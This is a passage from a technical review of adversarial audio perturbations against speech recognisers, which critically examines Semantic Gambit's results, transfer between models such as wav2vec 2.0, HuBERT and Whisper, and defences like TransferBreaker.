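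Xie and colleagues tested delays of 0, 0.5 and 1 second between the end of listening and the start of the window. The forecast always begins where the transcript ends, so with a one-second delay, about five of the 15 tokens cover words spoken during the delay. The forecast then ends about a second before the window does.

### Results without a delay

On clean LibriSpeech recordings, wav2vec 2.0 had a word error rate of 2.05%. Semantic Gambit raised it to 35.63% in the best setting, with one second of listening and no delay. The rate is calculated over the whole recording, so it depends heavily on how much of the recording the window takes up. In the same setting, the median error rate was 93.3% for sentences of 6 to 15 words and 27.2% for longer ones.

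The table gives word error rates averaged over the four listening times.

| Attack | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit | 27.9% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
| Same network, sound alone | 15.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Same network, true words in place of the forecast | 17.9% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| Universal perturbation | 13.8% | 13.9% | 12.2% |
| Re-implemented Neural Voice Camouflage | 6.1% | 5.0% | 6.4% |
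| PGD, whole recording | 14.2% | 13.6% | 12.8% |

The abstract reports a threefold increase over the previous state of the art, meaning the re-implemented Neural Voice Camouflage, whose best result was 12.23%. This baseline is weak because the re-implementation did worse than the universal perturbation in all 12 settings, and in one it reached only 2.16%, no better than white noise. A network could at least match the universal perturbation by ignoring its input, so something probably went wrong in training. The original network caused an error rate of 28.0% on another version of wav2vec 2.0 that it had not been trained against, though its perturbations covered most of each recording.

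The sound-only version of Semantic Gambit's own network is a better baseline. It reached an error rate of 15.15% in the setting where the full attack reached 35.63%, so adding text more than doubled the error rate.

### The forecast arrives too late

Semantic Gambit needs 0.66 seconds on average to produce a perturbation, and Llama accounts for nearly all of that time. This is fast in the first sense of "real time", since the perturbation lasts three seconds. But the attacker can't start playing the perturbation until it is ready. An attacker using the same hardware as Xie and colleagues, an A100 graphics card, therefore couldn't achieve the zero-delay or half-second results, because even the shortest measured time was 0.564 seconds.

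In the one-second results, the full attack averaged 17.0% and the sound-only attack 14.2%. The full attack did better in seven of the eight settings with a delay, so text probably still helps a little.

However, the sound-only network in this comparison waits for a language model it doesn't use. The network runs in about 3 milliseconds. It averages 15.6% without a delay and 17.1% with half a second allowed for slow audio equipment. The full attack's 17.0% is hardly an improvement on these figures.

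A faster language model could change this. Llama took about 44 milliseconds per token, and Xie and colleagues suggest a smaller model or faster serving software. *Earlybird* (2026) describes a speech recogniser with only 29 million parameters that guesses the next two words as it transcribes. Two words wouldn't cover three seconds, but predicting them might add almost no computing time.

The attacker network could also combine a forecast made 0.7 seconds ago with sound that has just arrived, since only the forecast takes long to compute. The published tests delay both the forecast and the sound.

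### Is it the forecast that helps?

If a faster model removed the delay, the relevant comparison would be 27.9% against 15.6%. Llama's predictions may not explain that gap, because the sound-only network lacks both the forecast and the transcript of what the person has already said. A transcript could help by itself, because the network would not have to recognise the words. Xie and colleagues didn't test the transcript without the forecast.

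Xie and colleagues also tried replacing the forecast with the victim model's own transcript of the clean window, cut to the same length of 15 tokens. This weakened the attack in nine of the 12 settings, including all four without a delay, though it should have strengthened the attack if success depended on predicting the words correctly. They suggest that imperfect forecasts keep the network from fitting one exact transcript too closely and teach it to disrupt a range of possible sentences. If they are right, a forecast is useful partly because of its errors, and a source of plausible text that needs less computation might work as well.

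The three exceptions all have a one-second delay. In these settings, the true words cover the whole window, while Llama's forecast starts a second too early. This is a hint that the content of the text matters, but three settings are too few to confirm it.

Two further tests would help. The first would give the network the forecast from a different recording, much as Chiquier and colleagues swapped perturbations between speakers. The second would check whether the attack does better on the recordings where Llama's forecast was correct.

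The gain also depends on the design of the network. Xie and colleagues tried three other ways of combining text and sound. Without a delay, these averaged between 17.9% and 20.1%, much closer to the result for sound alone than to the main design's 27.9%. One of the three is the main design without its two self-attention layers. With a delay, at least one of the alternatives beat the main design in seven of eight settings.

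#### Why longer listening seems to hurt

Without a delay, the error rate caused by Semantic Gambit fell from 35.63% after one second of listening to 20.57% after four. The rate for the sound-only version rose from 15.15% to 19.85%, so the benefit of text shrank from about 20 percentage points to less than one. This is odd because language models usually predict better with more context.

Xie and colleagues propose two causes. More clean speech before the window may help the victim model recover, and text may add less once the network has received more audio. They found that after four seconds the network spread its attention almost evenly over its input, but two changes meant to fix this mostly weakened the attack.

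Part of the fall comes from the choice of recordings, which have to be long enough for the listening time and the window. There were 1,850 such recordings for one second of listening and 1,051 for four. The recordings in the second group are longer on average, so the three-second window covers a smaller share of the words. PGD doesn't depend on listening time, yet the error rate under PGD also fell, from 17.01% to 12.18%.

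A fairer test keeps the perturbed window fixed. An attacker that listens for one second and then waits for one second perturbs the same stretch of the same recordings as an attacker that listens for two seconds and doesn't wait. Across the three such pairs in the results, the extra second of listening raised the average error rate from 16.4% to 25.3% with text and from 13.0% to 15.8% without. So listening longer helps when nothing else changes, and it helps more when the network also gets text.

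### One training run per setting

Each result comes from a single training run with a fixed random seed. The published confidence intervals are narrow (47.3% to 51.9% for the best setting's sentence average), but they reflect only the choice of test sentences, not how much the result would vary between training runs.

The pairs of settings with the same window give some idea of this. A universal perturbation ignores what the attacker has heard, so it should do equally well in both settings of a pair. PGD nearly does, with differences of at most 0.16 points, but the universal perturbation's error rates differ by 2.8, 2.5 and 0.1 points. The most likely reason is that Xie and colleagues trained a separate perturbation for each setting.

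The networks' results are also inconsistent. After one second of listening, the sound-only network did better with a half-second delay (19.57%) than with none (15.15%), although older information shouldn't be an advantage. With that delay, it also beat the full attack by three points. Xie and colleagues suspect a quirk of the network's design, but chance variation in training would also explain it.

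The average gains of two to three points with a delay are therefore uncertain. The 12-point gain without a delay is probably too large to be chance, but it comes from the best of four designs, and picking the best of several noisy results tends to overstate the gain. Repeating the main comparison with five seeds would take about 85 GPU-hours for one setting, a modest addition to the roughly 500 that the study used.

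### A search that should have won

Semantic Gambit beat PGD in 11 of 12 settings, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence that the forecast text makes up for the missing future audio. But the same PGD attack had also lost to the sound-only network in most settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats such results as a sign that the attack with more access, here PGD, can probably be improved.

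This PGD's settings look reasonable. It took 40 steps, each a fifth of the maximum perturbation size, which is enough to reach the limit and then move around within it. But PGD has worked much better for other groups. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, ran 100 steps against one version of wav2vec 2.0 and tested the results on a larger version. The larger model's error rate rose from 2.85% to 45.89% at an SNR of 25 dB.

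Those perturbations covered whole recordings. If a three-second window contains a third of the words, the same effect confined to that window would give an error rate of about 16%. So perturbations made for a different model, with less than a third of the energy, would roughly match Xie and colleagues' PGD, which had full access to its victim. The comparison is rough because the victims aren't identical. Xie and colleagues call theirs the base version in one place and the large version in others, and its clean error rate of about 2% fits the large version better.

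More PGD steps might help. Olivier and Raj's *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) used 200 steps, each a tenth of the limit. At 35 dB, its PGD attack caused error rates between 45.3% and 103% across the sizes of Whisper, and 75.9% on another encoder-decoder recogniser. A perturbation at 35 dB has about a thirtieth of the energy it has at 20 dB. Again, the perturbations covered the whole recording.

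Another possibility is that PGD succeeded in raising the CTC loss, but this loss can grow a great deal without many more words being transcribed incorrectly. The attacker network trains on the same loss, but it may produce a different kind of perturbation that happens to cause more errors. Comparing the losses that the two attacks reached would show which explanation is right.

One could also easily start PGD from Semantic Gambit's own perturbation and keep the best result found along the way. That search could not do worse than the network, and any gain would show how much the network's perturbation could still be improved.

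### Other recordings

To check that the network hadn't just adapted to audiobooks, Xie and colleagues trained a second one on Common Voice, a collection of recordings of volunteers around the world reading short sentences into their own microphones. They gave both networks the same number of training steps and tested each on both collections, without a delay. The table shows the median increase in word error rate, in percentage points.

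| Trained on | Tested on | 1 s heard | 2 s heard | 3 s heard | 4 s heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | LibriSpeech | 33 | 29 | 19 | 16 |
| Common Voice | LibriSpeech | 18 | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| LibriSpeech | Common Voice | 183 | 182 | 155 | 158 |
| Common Voice | Common Voice | 175 | 192 | 157 | 94 |

On Common Voice, the network trained on LibriSpeech audiobooks did about as well as the one trained on Common Voice, and much better after four seconds of listening. Common Voice clips average only 5.3 seconds, so few are long enough to train an attack that listens for four seconds and then needs a three-second window. On LibriSpeech, the Common Voice network had 55% to 89% of the LibriSpeech network's effect.

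The increases on Common Voice are very large because the recogniser inserted many words that nobody had said. Its error rate on these recordings was already high before any attack, at about 26%, and the window covers more than half of a typical clip. The results can therefore be used to compare the two networks on the same collection, but not to compare the two collections.

These results make it unlikely that the attack depends on the sound of studio-quality audiobooks. They are weaker evidence about the forecast's contribution, because Xie and colleagues ran this test only with the full attack, and a universal perturbation might carry over just as well.

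Testing the forecast on other material would be useful, because LibriSpeech is an easy case for a language model. Its recordings are of public-domain books, many of which Llama may well have seen in training. Common Voice sentences are also read aloud, whereas people in conversation break off, repeat themselves and interrupt each other, which probably makes their next words harder to guess.

The attack's effect depends more on the recogniser under attack than on the recordings. The same perturbations kept part of their effect on HuBERT, a recogniser related to wav2vec 2.0, but had almost none on Whisper.

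### Not yet played in a room

Xie and colleagues added all their perturbations in software and left over-the-air tests to future work. In a room, the attacker would have to transcribe speech from a distance, and mistakes in the transcript would cause errors in Llama's forecast of the coming words.

The loudness would also be harder to control, since the attacker couldn't scale the perturbation to speech not yet heard. Xie and colleagues argue that a real attacker could set the loudspeaker's volume. But their check with energy estimated from earlier speech assumed no delay and three seconds of listening, whereas the best result came after only one second. They also did not rerun the attack at the estimated levels. All the attacks they compared were scaled using the actual energy of the coming speech, so this probably doesn't affect the ranking much.

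An attacker may not need a forecast. *GhostPrefix* (October 2026) describes a fixed sound that plays before the speech and is meant to work whatever the person says and whenever they start.

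## Transfer from one speech model to another, 2020–2026

Most error rates reported for attacker networks were measured on the recogniser the network trained against. But a speaker who wants privacy rarely knows which recogniser is being used, so the perturbation has to work on models it wasn't made for. Early experiments with speech suggested that perturbations hardly ever transfer in this way.

### Nine copies of one recogniser

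Abdullah and colleagues made the test as easy for the attacker as they could. They trained DeepSpeech nine times with the same data and settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They took 98 recordings that all nine copies transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's search to make one copy output a chosen phrase, such as "open the door". Using 11 phrases and several versions of each attack, some louder than others, they produced 17,243 perturbed recordings.

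None of these recordings made another copy output the chosen phrase or even rank it among its ten most likely transcripts. Training new copies from the same seed made no difference. Graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order, so rounding errors vary between runs, and over long training these tiny differences grow into different decision boundaries. Another 240,000 recordings, perturbed using PGD with the change to any sample limited to 5%, also failed.

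Some perturbations transferred when the target sentence was almost the same as the spoken one. Abdullah and colleagues used the second most likely transcript as the target, for example "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Faint perturbations transferred 6.5% of the time and louder ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript, the rates fell to 3% and 31%.

A transfer counted only when the other copy output the exact target. An attack that turned "open the door" into "open a daw" would have counted as a failure, although it would suit an attacker who only wants to spoil a transcript.

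In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: input type, the use of MFCCs, the use of recurrent layers, output type, vocabulary size and sequence length. A simple calculation illustrates the effect of length. If each character of the target had an independent 90% chance of being transcribed correctly by the new model, "open the door" would come out right 25% of the time, and "The fault dear is not in our stars", another of the 2020 phrases, 3% of the time.

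Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, disputed the conclusion that transfer almost always fails. They used the same kind of gradient search on DeepSpeech and produced recordings that also worked on Microsoft's commercial recogniser, Bing. In their view, the earlier perturbations failed because they contained only weak features of the target phrase, not because of anything inherent in speech recognisers.

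The two sets of results are compatible, because transfer can be possible but still very rare for perturbations that do just enough to fool one model. The 40% rate for louder perturbations also fits Chen and colleagues' explanation. But people can hear stronger features more easily, and the strongest possible version of "open the door" is a recording of somebody saying it.

### Recognisers with a shared past

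Olivier and Raj tested untargeted perturbations too, and included recognisers with self-supervised pretraining. These models, which include wav2vec 2.0, first learn from recordings without transcripts, for example by working out what belongs in a masked stretch of speech. Their developers then fine-tune them, or train them further, on a smaller amount of transcribed speech.

The table shows transfer between pairs of recognisers. The untargeted perturbations had an SNR of 25 dB, and without an attack the recognisers got 3% to 6% of words wrong. In the last column, the word error rate compares the transcript with the attacker's chosen sentence, so a low rate means the attack succeeded.

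| Made on | Tested on | What the two share | Untargeted: WER | Targeted: WER against the chosen sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 h | Pretrained encoder | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | wav2vec 2.0 large | Pretraining method | 45.9% | 91.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 h | Pretraining method | 37.5% | 62.7% |
| LSTM with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | Finished encoder | 121% | 85.8% |
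| LSTM with CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | Training data | 34.3% | 108% |
| Transformer with CTC | LSTM encoder-decoder | Training data | 14.1% | 95.8% |

The two LSTM recognisers use the same encoder and differ only in how they turn its output into text. An untargeted perturbation made on one ruined the other's transcripts, but a targeted one almost always failed to transfer. Between wav2vec 2.0 models, even targeted perturbations partly transferred, which Olivier and Raj believed nobody had seen before in speech recognition.

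Another of their experiments isolates the effect of a shared pretrained encoder. They attacked the base encoder before any fine-tuning, pushing its output for the perturbed speech as far as possible from its output for the clean speech, which requires no transcript. At 20 dB, the two recognisers fine-tuned from that encoder had error rates of 82.3% and 96.4% on the perturbed speech. The large wav2vec 2.0, which has a different encoder, had an error rate of only 10.0%, and four recognisers without self-supervised pretraining had rates between 8.4% and 23.5%.

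In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) extended the targeted result to three other self-supervised models, HuBERT, Data2Vec and WavLM. They removed possible causes one at a time and concluded that self-supervised pretraining was the main one. The training method that made speech recognisers more accurate therefore also seems to have given them shared weaknesses.

### Trained generators on unfamiliar recognisers

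All of these perturbations came from searches. A generator's perturbations could transfer better, because it has to find patterns that work across many recordings, or worse, because it may overfit to the one model it was trained to attack. UAPG's universal perturbations had already caused errors on 69% to 81% of clips in unseen classifiers, but those models only choose from a short list of labels.

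Neural Voice Camouflage provides the first evidence of transfer for transcription. Its attack was trained only on DeepSpeech but raised the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 from 3.8% on clean speech to 28.0%. White noise at the same amplitude limit had almost no effect (3.9%), and noise at more than six times the amplitude still caused fewer errors than the attack (22.0%). However, the attack added only about 35% as many errors on wav2vec 2.0 as on DeepSpeech.

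The transferred attack also corrupts fewer characters in each wrong word. Chiquier and colleagues measured a character error rate of 6.4% on wav2vec 2.0 and 51.4% on DeepSpeech. Assuming about five characters per word, counting the space, wav2vec 2.0 got little more than one character wrong per wrong word, and DeepSpeech more than three. A reader could probably work out many of the words that wav2vec 2.0 misspelt, so the attack protects privacy less than the 28.0% word error rate suggests.

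Nobody knows which part of the perturbation transferred. It may be a general pattern, since perturbations still disturbed DeepSpeech when Chiquier and colleagues swapped them between speakers. Repeating the swap on wav2vec 2.0 would have shown whether matching the perturbation to the speech still mattered there.

Xie and colleagues ran a larger test with Semantic Gambit. They trained one set of networks on wav2vec 2.0 and another on HuBERT, then tested each set on the other recogniser. They also tested the wav2vec 2.0 networks on Whisper-small, and tried a universal perturbation for comparison. The table gives word error rates averaged over the four listening times. Without an attack, the rate is about 2% for HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 and 4% for Whisper-small.

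| | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Gambit, wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT | 14.7% | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| Universal perturbation, wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT | 8.8% | 8.9% | 7.7% |
| Semantic Gambit, HuBERT to wav2vec 2.0 | 7.5% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Semantic Gambit, wav2vec 2.0 to Whisper-small | 4.5% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

The best result on HuBERT was 19.05%, after one second of listening and with no delay. In that setting, the median error rate within the perturbed three seconds was 55.6%. But Semantic Gambit is fast enough only for the one-second delay on the hardware its developers used, and the results with that delay range from 5.0% to 10.8%.

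With that delay, the network beats the universal perturbation by only about 1.5 percentage points, and single training runs can easily differ by more than that. The universal perturbation also loses less of its effect when moved to another model. Over all 12 settings, it kept 57% of its added errors on HuBERT, while Semantic Gambit kept 48%. Part of what a network gains by responding to the speech therefore seems specific to the model it was trained to attack. Xie and colleagues similarly reason that if even a fixed sound transfers, the weakness lies in this family of recognisers, not in their generator.

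They also report that wav2vec 2.0 is the better surrogate. Across all settings, transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT averaged 11.3%, and transfer in the other direction averaged 8.4%. This difference comes mostly from the results without a delay. With a delay, the averages were 9.6% and 8.8%. They suggest, but didn't test, that the difference is due to pretraining. HuBERT learns to predict which of many sound clusters each moment belongs to, while wav2vec 2.0 learns to tell the right piece of speech from wrong ones, which may produce more regular features.

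*Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Wu and colleagues, describes a generator that Farooq and colleagues built specifically for transfer. Like AdvGAN, it trains against a discriminator, and it uses a self-supervised audio model to preserve the transcript and the sound quality. Because the attack preserves the transcript, it isn't meant to disrupt transcription. Its targets are more likely to be detectors of synthetic speech, so it offers little evidence about speech recognisers.

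### Why Whisper-small is hardly affected

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on Whisper-small, and none raised its average error rate by more than 0.54 percentage points. Within the three perturbed seconds, the median error rate was zero in every setting. They got the same result when they replaced the forecast with the true words, replaced the generator with a universal perturbation, or trained on HuBERT instead of wav2vec 2.0. They infer that the attacks had so little effect because of Whisper's design.

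They propose several reasons:

- Whisper receives a spectrogram in mel bands, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT both learn their own filters from the raw waveform.
- wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT use CTC, while Whisper's decoder can draw on the text so far to override a damaged sound that doesn't fit the sentence.
- Whisper's encoder processes up to 30 seconds at once and can use the clean speech on either side of the perturbed window.
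- Whisper trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, which may have made it less sensitive to brief distortions.

Their experiments varied the attack but not these features of the victim, so all four explanations are untested. Other studies provide some evidence on the first two. DeepSpeech works from a spectrogram and wav2vec 2.0 from the waveform, yet Neural Voice Camouflage partly transferred from one to the other, so a different front end is not enough to stop transfer. A decoder that writes text piece by piece isn't enough either, because Olivier and Raj found nearly complete untargeted transfer from a CTC recogniser to an encoder-decoder that shared its encoder.

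Clean context would be the easiest explanation to check. It would take only one more run on the same test sentences, using a universal perturbation that covers the whole recording and so leaves Whisper no clean speech to use.

Whisper isn't hard to fool in general. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (June 2026) reports a 61.1% error rate after 50 steps of PGD computed directly on Whisper-small. Xie and colleagues suggest training a generator against Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT simultaneously. Baluja and Fischer's image generators transferred better after training against three classifiers, but nobody has reported the equivalent experiment for live speech.

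### Rebuilding the speech instead of adding to it

Two studies from 2026 report much stronger transfer than the trained generators achieved. Both compute a separate perturbation for each recording, and neither tests a trained generator.

In the June study, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, alter a description of the speech and then rebuild the sound from it:

x′ = V(E(x) + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ 0.1·‖E(x)‖

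Here E is WavLM's encoder, which turns the recording x into a series of feature vectors, and V is a vocoder, a network that turns such vectors back into sound. Both stay frozen during the search, which takes 50 gradient steps to find the change δ that makes the correct transcript least likely for Whisper-small, with a penalty on jittery features and on extra energy above 6 kHz. Processing one recording takes about ten seconds, so the method is far too slow for live speech.

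The idea is that a change in sound features should affect every recogniser similarly, while a change to individual samples may exploit one model's peculiarities. Recordings whose features were perturbed using Whisper-small gave error rates of 75.4% on that model, 53.0% on Whisper-large, 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0 and 39.8% on HuBERT. These perturbations can therefore transfer from Whisper to the CTC recognisers, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Most ordinary waveform perturbations made on Whisper-small left both CTC recognisers close to their normal error rates.

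The attack may have transferred more easily to HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 because it searched among WavLM's features. WavLM is a self-supervised model from the same family, so its features resemble theirs, even though the attack took its loss from Whisper. Repeating the attack with an encoder from outside that family would show how much this similarity matters.

Liao and colleagues' attack rebuilds the speech but keeps the words recognizable. Human listeners who transcribed the altered recordings had an error rate of only 5.5%. Ten volunteers also compared altered recordings with the originals and judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. Bhattacharya and colleagues ran no such test on their codec generator, which rebuilds speech in a similar way. Liao and colleagues also tested rebuilding without the attack term in the loss, and the error rate was 6.6%, close to the 4.8% for the original recordings.

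Less drastic methods can also make a perturbation depend less on its surrogate. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) still add a sound to the waveform, but they include a loss that steers it towards basic acoustic features that different recognisers share. They found that this improved the transfer of existing attacks among three recognisers. Other methods in the survey by Wen and colleagues inject noise during the search or optimise against several models together. A generator could train with any of these losses, since they change only the training objective.

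### From a public model to its private descendants

Companies often build a recogniser by fine-tuning a public model such as Whisper on their own recordings and keeping the result private. The second study, *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, October 2026), showed that this secrecy gives little protection. The researchers made perturbations on four public models with a PGD variant, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and tested them on versions fine-tuned for Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attack never queried the private model, and it still worked after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 hours of speech.

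A first-order estimate explains why ancestry matters so much. For a small perturbation of size ε in direction u, the victim's loss rises by roughly

ε · ⟨∇L_victim(x), u⟩

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. An attacker without the victim's gradient uses the surrogate's gradient to choose the perturbation's direction, so the perturbation transfers to the extent that the two gradients point the same way. Fine-tuning starts from the public model's weights, and the results suggest that it preserves much of this alignment.

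#### Training against the attacker's direction

The usual defence, adversarial fine-tuning, trains the new model on perturbations computed from its own current gradients. In the same approximation, this adds a penalty of ε·‖∇L_victim‖, which discourages sensitivity in every direction. Nafez and colleagues consider this too demanding for speech recognition. They instead compute the training perturbations on the frozen public model, so the penalty discourages sensitivity only in that model's worst direction, the one an outside attacker would use.

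TransferBreaker also penalizes the difference between the private model's internal representation of perturbed speech and the public model's representation of the same speech without a perturbation. It adds a second kind of training perturbation, which first follows the public model's gradient and gradually shifts to the private model's. Each perturbed training recording gets one of the two kinds with equal probability.

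Under attack from the public model, standard adversarial fine-tuning reduced the average error rate from 92.6% to 42.8%, and TransferBreaker reduced it to 27.8%. TransferBreaker was less accurate on clean speech, with an error rate of 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The protection is weaker if the attacker knows about it. An informed attacker can apply TransferBreaker to the same public model with different recordings, and use the result as a surrogate. The table shows the word error rates for Polish and Portuguese, averaged over three of the recognisers.

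| Fine-tuned on | Clean speech | Attack from the public model | Attack by an informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model's perturbations only | 15.2% | 23.0% | 56.7% |
| Those plus standard adversarial examples | 16.5% | 28.9% | 45.2% |
| TransferBreaker | 15.8% | 24.0% | 43.1% |

The defence trained only on the public model's perturbations is slightly better than TransferBreaker against the attack it was trained on, but much worse against an informed attacker, whose surrogate has a different worst direction. TransferBreaker's more elaborate perturbations help against the informed attacker, but are only about two points better than standard adversarial examples.

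These attacks all add a sound to the waveform. Liao and colleagues tested their rebuilt speech on four versions of Whisper-small that had undergone other forms of adversarial training. It still produced error rates of 67% to 71%, compared with 30% to 39% for the best added perturbations. A defence trained on added sounds may therefore do little against rebuilt speech, and the same could be true of TransferBreaker.

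*DivNet* (2026) tries to counter shared ancestry by giving each device slightly different weights, so that a perturbation made on one device should work less well on another. Small differences alone are unlikely to be enough. They stopped targeted perturbations from transferring between copies of DeepSpeech, but each of those copies had been trained from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same public model stayed vulnerable to untargeted perturbations. The differences would have to make the models' gradients point in different directions. An attacker could also train one generator against several devices' weights, hoping it would work on the rest.

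### What decides whether a perturbation transfers

The attacker's aim affects transfer most clearly, because a targeted perturbation must cause the same mistake in both models, while an untargeted one can cause any mistake in each. This difference appears within a single pair of models, the two recognisers with a shared LSTM encoder. The early failures are therefore less discouraging for voice protection than for attacks that issue commands.

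Transfer also depends heavily on how loud the perturbation is. When Olivier and Raj made the perturbations from the pretrained encoder quieter, from 20 to 30 dB, the error rates of the two recognisers fine-tuned from it fell from 82.3% and 96.4% to 28.6% and 48.8%. Very quiet perturbations may not transfer at all between models that aren't closely related. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) reports attacks on networks that clean up noisy speech, using perturbations too faint for people to notice. These perturbations failed to transfer even between three released versions of the same denoiser, Demucs, although earlier work had found that audible perturbations can transfer between models.

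Shared ancestry between models can matter more than the size of the perturbation, however. The perturbations for fine-tuned models had a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, compared with 20 dB for Semantic Gambit. They therefore had less than a fifth of the relative energy, yet they caused far more errors than Semantic Gambit did on HuBERT. Some of that gap arises because Semantic Gambit perturbs only a three-second window. If that window holds a third of the words, covering the whole recording would increase the seven points it added to the error rate with a one-second delay to about 21, still well below the 76 points added for the fine-tuned models.

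The effect of architecture on transfer is the least certain, because recognisers with different designs usually also differ in training data and pretraining. Whisper-small differs from wav2vec 2.0 in nearly every respect, so it is a hard test of transfer, but it is difficult to tell which difference caused the result.

The comparison between Semantic Gambit and the attacks on fine-tuned models is also uneven because Semantic Gambit is a trained generator, while the other attacks use a search. Researchers have tested the trained generators for transcription only on recognisers that share no pretraining with the ones used to train them, which are the harder cases. An eavesdropper might well use a fine-tuned version of a public model, and a generator trained on that public model could do much better there than on HuBERT. Researchers could test this by running Neural Voice Camouflage or Semantic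 Gambit, already trained on a public recogniser, against a fine-tuned version of it.
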